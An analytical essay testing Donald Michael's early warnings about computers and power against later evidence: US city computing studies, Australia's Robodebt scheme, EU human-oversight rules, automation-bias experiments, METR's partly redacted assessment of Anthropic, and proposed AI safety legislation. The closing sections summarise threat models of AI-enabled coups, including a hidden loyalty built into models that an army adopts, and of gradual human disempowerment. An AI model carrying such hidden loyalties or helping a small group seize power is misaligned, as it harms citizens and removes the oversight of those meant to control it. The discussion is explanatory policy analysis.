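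Dutton and Kraemer also found that managers in governments with more advanced systems did not use computer information appreciably more. The best predictor of use was the chief executive's support for computing, and even that was weak. Their example of useful information was a list of city employees in order of annual pay, which showed that police personnel dominated the top of the list. A manager who had it before the council did would have an advantage in a pay dispute, which fits Michael's point about privileged information. But anyone could have understood the list, so the example doesn't support his idea that power would go to people with a rare understanding of computers.

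Kling and Kraemer (1981), in *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, examined which tasks more than 700 city and county governments had computerised. Governments mainly used computers for internal administration, for basic services such as police, fire, highways and sanitation, and for enforcing laws and regulations. Kling and Kraemer reasoned that if governments were using computers mainly to help citizens, most of the systems would instead provide direct services and give people more choices. They concluded that computing had reinforced existing priorities and widened the choices of top administrators.

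They gave no percentages for this pattern, and it has another possible explanation. Finance and police departments keep large numbers of standard records, which computers handle well, so they might have been among the first to computerise regardless of who held power.

### From city records to national models

These studies are a poor test of Michael's fears about national policy models, because the cities made little use of anything similar. The closest equivalents were data banks of facts about the population and the local economy, which were sometimes used in simulations. Kraemer and Dutton found that each kind of official generally used them in only about 10% of cities. Managers relied much more on routine records of spending, staff and workloads. In about half the cities, they regularly used these records to monitor departments, make decisions and support their policy positions. A payroll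 contains few of the programmed assumptions that make a war game hard to check, and city government is far less secretive than nuclear planning.

Kraemer and Dutton also compared officials with one another, and said their work could only suggest how computing affected the balance between government and the public, which was Michael's main concern. If a mayor and a city manager kept the same influence over each other while both became harder for citizens to question, the ratings would not show the change.

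The city studies provide more evidence on the gap in Michael's argument between understanding the machines and governing. The planners with the most relevant skills usually gained no influence, and they did better in large cities where they already had some independence. Kraemer and Dutton cited evidence that this was also true at higher levels. In case studies of federal, state and local agencies, Alan Westin had found no sign that information specialists were displacing top and middle managers. Hoffman had concluded in a 1977 study of the Soviet Union that computers were helping the Communist Party's leaders pursue their traditional goals.

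Michael wrote that privileged information helps people both gain power and keep it. The evidence that it helps them keep power is much stronger. The officials whom voters and legislators had to hold to account would therefore mostly be ones they already knew, but these officials would now have better information than the people questioning them.

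## Does his argument hold for today's automated decisions and AI?

Much of Michael's argument fits today's automated decisions, but different cases support different parts of it. Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that almost anyone could follow, but it did great harm because officials didn't disclose its legal weakness. The most advanced AI is a harder case because the companies that build it hold information that even governments lack, and their own engineers can't fully explain how the systems reach their answers.

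Michael seems to have had little influence on the people who now write about these questions. In 2014 a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Donald N. Michael on our future cybernation*, quoted him on the demand for professional workers and on his "almost separate" society of computer experts, but not on public opinion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, by the philosopher Mathias Risse, starts from Winner instead. Recent writers whose arguments resemble Michael's probably arrived at them independently.

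### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist who studies technology, gave the most useful account of why outsiders can't follow automated decisions in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). She separated three sources of opacity:

- **Secrecy.** A company or government hides how a system works, to protect a trade secret, for example, or to stop people gaming it.
- **Lack of technical skill.** Most people can't read computer code, so publishing it tells them little.
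- **The workings of learned models.** A machine learning system sets its own internal weights from data, and these may not correspond to any reasons a person would recognise.

One of her examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining why a digit is an 8 might point to its two closed loops. The network instead combines the brightness of many pixels using weights it adjusted during training, and an engineer can print out every weight without finding anything that represents a loop.

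The first two sources match Michael's points about privileged information and about most people's inability to judge between programs. The third is closer to Wiener's warning about machines that learn.

Learned models strengthen Michael's conclusion about the public but weaken his conclusion about experts. He expected a few people to understand the computers and gain power from that understanding. If nobody fully understands a model, power is more likely to go to whoever owns it and decides how to use it. Disclosure can end secrecy, and a good explainer can make up for a lack of skill, but neither helps much with a model that its own builders don't fully understand. Burrell considered the option of not using machine learning at all in some critical areas.

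### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated method to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the method "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

Welfare payments in Australia depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only totals for a longer period, often a whole year. The system compared those totals with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the figures differed, it prompted the person to explain. If the person didn't answer, or could no longer find old payslips, it spread the total evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the payments. Staff had previously asked employers for the missing details. Without that step,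 the department could plan for hundreds of thousands of checks a year instead of about 20,000.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claims benefits only when she isn't earning. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights.

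| | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,950 |

She received A$7,800 and was entitled to all of it, but the system calculates that she owes A$5,850. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. People who move in and out of work rarely earn such a steady income, and they are the most likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

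When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

This was a programmed assumption in Michael's sense, but a simple one. Welfare recipients, lawyers and journalists were publicly attacking income averaging within months of the full launch in 2016. They needed no training in computing to see what was wrong with it. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence for Michael's view that most people can't judge a program.

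It is much better evidence for his view of privileged information. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers took to the cabinet the next year omitted this warning, so even most of the elected politicians who approved the scheme didn't know. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed, which would have made the question public, nor changed its method. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, but the responsible department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone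 only in November 2019, after its own solicitor-general had advised against it.

Robodebt also fits Michael's fear that planners would treat an individual's complaint as too small to matter. A person who appealed might win, but the department continued the scheme for everyone else. Responsibility was also hard to assign, because ministers relied on what officials told them while officials pointed to the policy that ministers wanted. The ministers and senior public servants involved already ran the welfare system and did not belong to a technical elite. This matches the finding from American cities that computing mostly reinforced existing power.

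### Does a human reviewer help?

The European Union's main legal response to automated decisions is human oversight. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Developers must build these systems so that the person overseeing one can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. That person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must in most cases confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

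These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, the Act might not cover another system like Robodebt. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and income averaging is such a rule.

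The law also assumes that reviewers will notice when a system is wrong. The most relevant experiment comes from the European Commission's own research centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some were advised by a system that discriminated and others by one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

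A reviewer who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice discrimination, because each rejection can look reasonable on its own. Someone comparing hundreds of decisions can see the pattern. The result is therefore stronger evidence against case-by-case review than against human oversight in general.

Reviewers also miss errors that they could in principle catch in a single case. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received sound advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial was small, and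 a doctor with a real patient could order more tests. Still, the doctors were working in their own field and were free to ignore the advice.

A human reviewer can end up approving whatever an automated system recommends, with the legal power to reject a recommendation but no good way to tell when to use it. This problem is likely to grow, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

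### What AI companies keep to themselves

Michael expected the government to hold the privileged information, but private companies hold it for frontier AI (the most capable models), and the government is an outsider.

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the nonprofit evaluator METR extensive internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

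This may well be a good reason. If the details would help competitors move faster, publishing them could increase the danger the assessment was meant to measure. Military planners also had good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders then, like outsiders now, could not judge whether a redaction was justified without seeing the redacted text.

METR secured some protection for its readers. It could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public in 1962 knew far less about what was missing from a war game. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Full publication would not have given a lay reader a clear answer, which supports Michael's point about complexity.

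An earlier document from the same company shows how secrecy can matter even when the point is simple. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compared what Anthropic told the public about its August 2026 risk report with what it told METR. In the public version, Anthropic described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

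"Not yet 2" and "1.97" leave different impressions, and the difference mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR is the kind of rival expert who could answer Michael's argument, but it saw the data because Anthropic agreed to share them. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objected that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. The Office of Technology Assessment depended on Congress for its money, but not on the Pentagon, whose figures it was checking.

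### Putting government evaluators inside the companies

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want to replace this permission with a legal duty. They published an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November 2026. Jacobs argued in the announcement that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills would rely on independent organisations for the checks.

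Evaluators inside a company could see a problem before it was played down in the public version of a report. They would also be there at the right time, whereas timing was one of the Office of Technology Assessment's weaknesses. But most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered its biggest problem because AI is advancing quickly. The bill is still a draft with one Republican sponsor.

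The bill would also move privileged information from a company to a small group of officials, who would themselves need oversight. It would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre new powers, including one to make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, says the White House had drawn the centre's staff into reporting informally to one of its offices, although the centre is supposed to be independent. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

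Michael doubted that regulators would use their powers vigorously. The centre's situation suggests another danger, that a president could use what the evaluators learn while Congress and the public learn nothing. A duty to publish at least the evaluators' conclusions and to brief members of both parties on the rest would reduce this danger.

### Who loses control?

Two papers from 2025 describe how AI might concentrate power far more than Michael imagined, but they differ on who would hold it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. Leaders of past coups needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and they sometimes refused. If AI systems could do those jobs, coup leaders would no longer need their cooperation.

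The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts. Or a few people might keep for themselves the best models for strategy, hacking and weapons design. The third is the closest to Michael's privileged information, except that the group would control the AI that produces the analysis as well as the analysis itself.

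In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Governments and firms serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and one that refuses may fall behind its competitors. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies rather than wages has less reason to listen to voters. Even the people formally in charge might come to approve whatever their AI systems recommend.

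Michael did not distinguish between rule by a few people and rule by no one in particular, and his argument has elements of both. His "governing elite" resembles the small group in *AI-Enabled Coups*. But his account of how power would shift is closer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because he expected organisations to adopt computers under competitive pressure and Congress to let responsibility pass to the machines that produced the plans.

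The distinction affects which remedies would work. Davidson and colleagues want developers to check their models for hidden loyalties and to share powerful capabilities among several parties, so that no group has them alone. Sharing would do little against gradual disempowerment, since ten competing organisations could all replace their staff for the same reasons. Preventing that would require limiting the competition or the decisions people may hand over to AI.

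Both papers are forecasts, and neither can cite a case in which the whole process has happened. The studies of American cities fit the first paper better than the second, but they are a weak guide to systems that might replace a police force, because the computers in those studies kept payroll records and could not do so.

### Could AI help citizens check the experts?

Anyone with a phone can now ask an AI model to explain a law or a piece of code, which is a serious objection to Michael's claim that most people would never be able to follow the argument. A citizen with the two invented programs about a nuclear attack could ask a model to change one assumption at a time until they understood why the totals differed. Michael's layman would have needed a patient expert to do this.

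The same help would have been valuable to someone with a Robodebt letter. They could have used a good model to learn that a yearly total doesn't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, and then to draft an appeal. Widely available AI makes up for a lack of skill in this way, but it does much less to overcome secrecy. A model could not have revealed the 2014 legal advice, and no public model can examine the evidence Anthropic redacted.

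Citizens would also need a way to check the AI. The doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice despite their medical degrees, and a citizen who asks a model about an unfamiliar subject is less equipped than they were to recognize bad advice. Comparing models from different companies would help, just as comparing three agencies' estimates helped Congress, although models trained on much the same text may share mistakes. Comparison is most important when the subject is AI itself, because the company under scrutiny may also supply the model the citizen consults.

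Risse compares AI to traffic infrastructure, which can bring people together or keep some of them from suitable work, depending on how planners design it. He thinks AI could greatly strengthen democracy, but only with deliberate effort. Publishing the data and assumptions behind official decisions would be part of that effort, because a citizen's AI model can examine them only if they are public.

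Officials and companies will have AI too, and the companies may have stronger models than the ones they sell to the public. An agency can now produce an elaborate computer analysis in an afternoon, and its critics will need AI just to read it before the vote.
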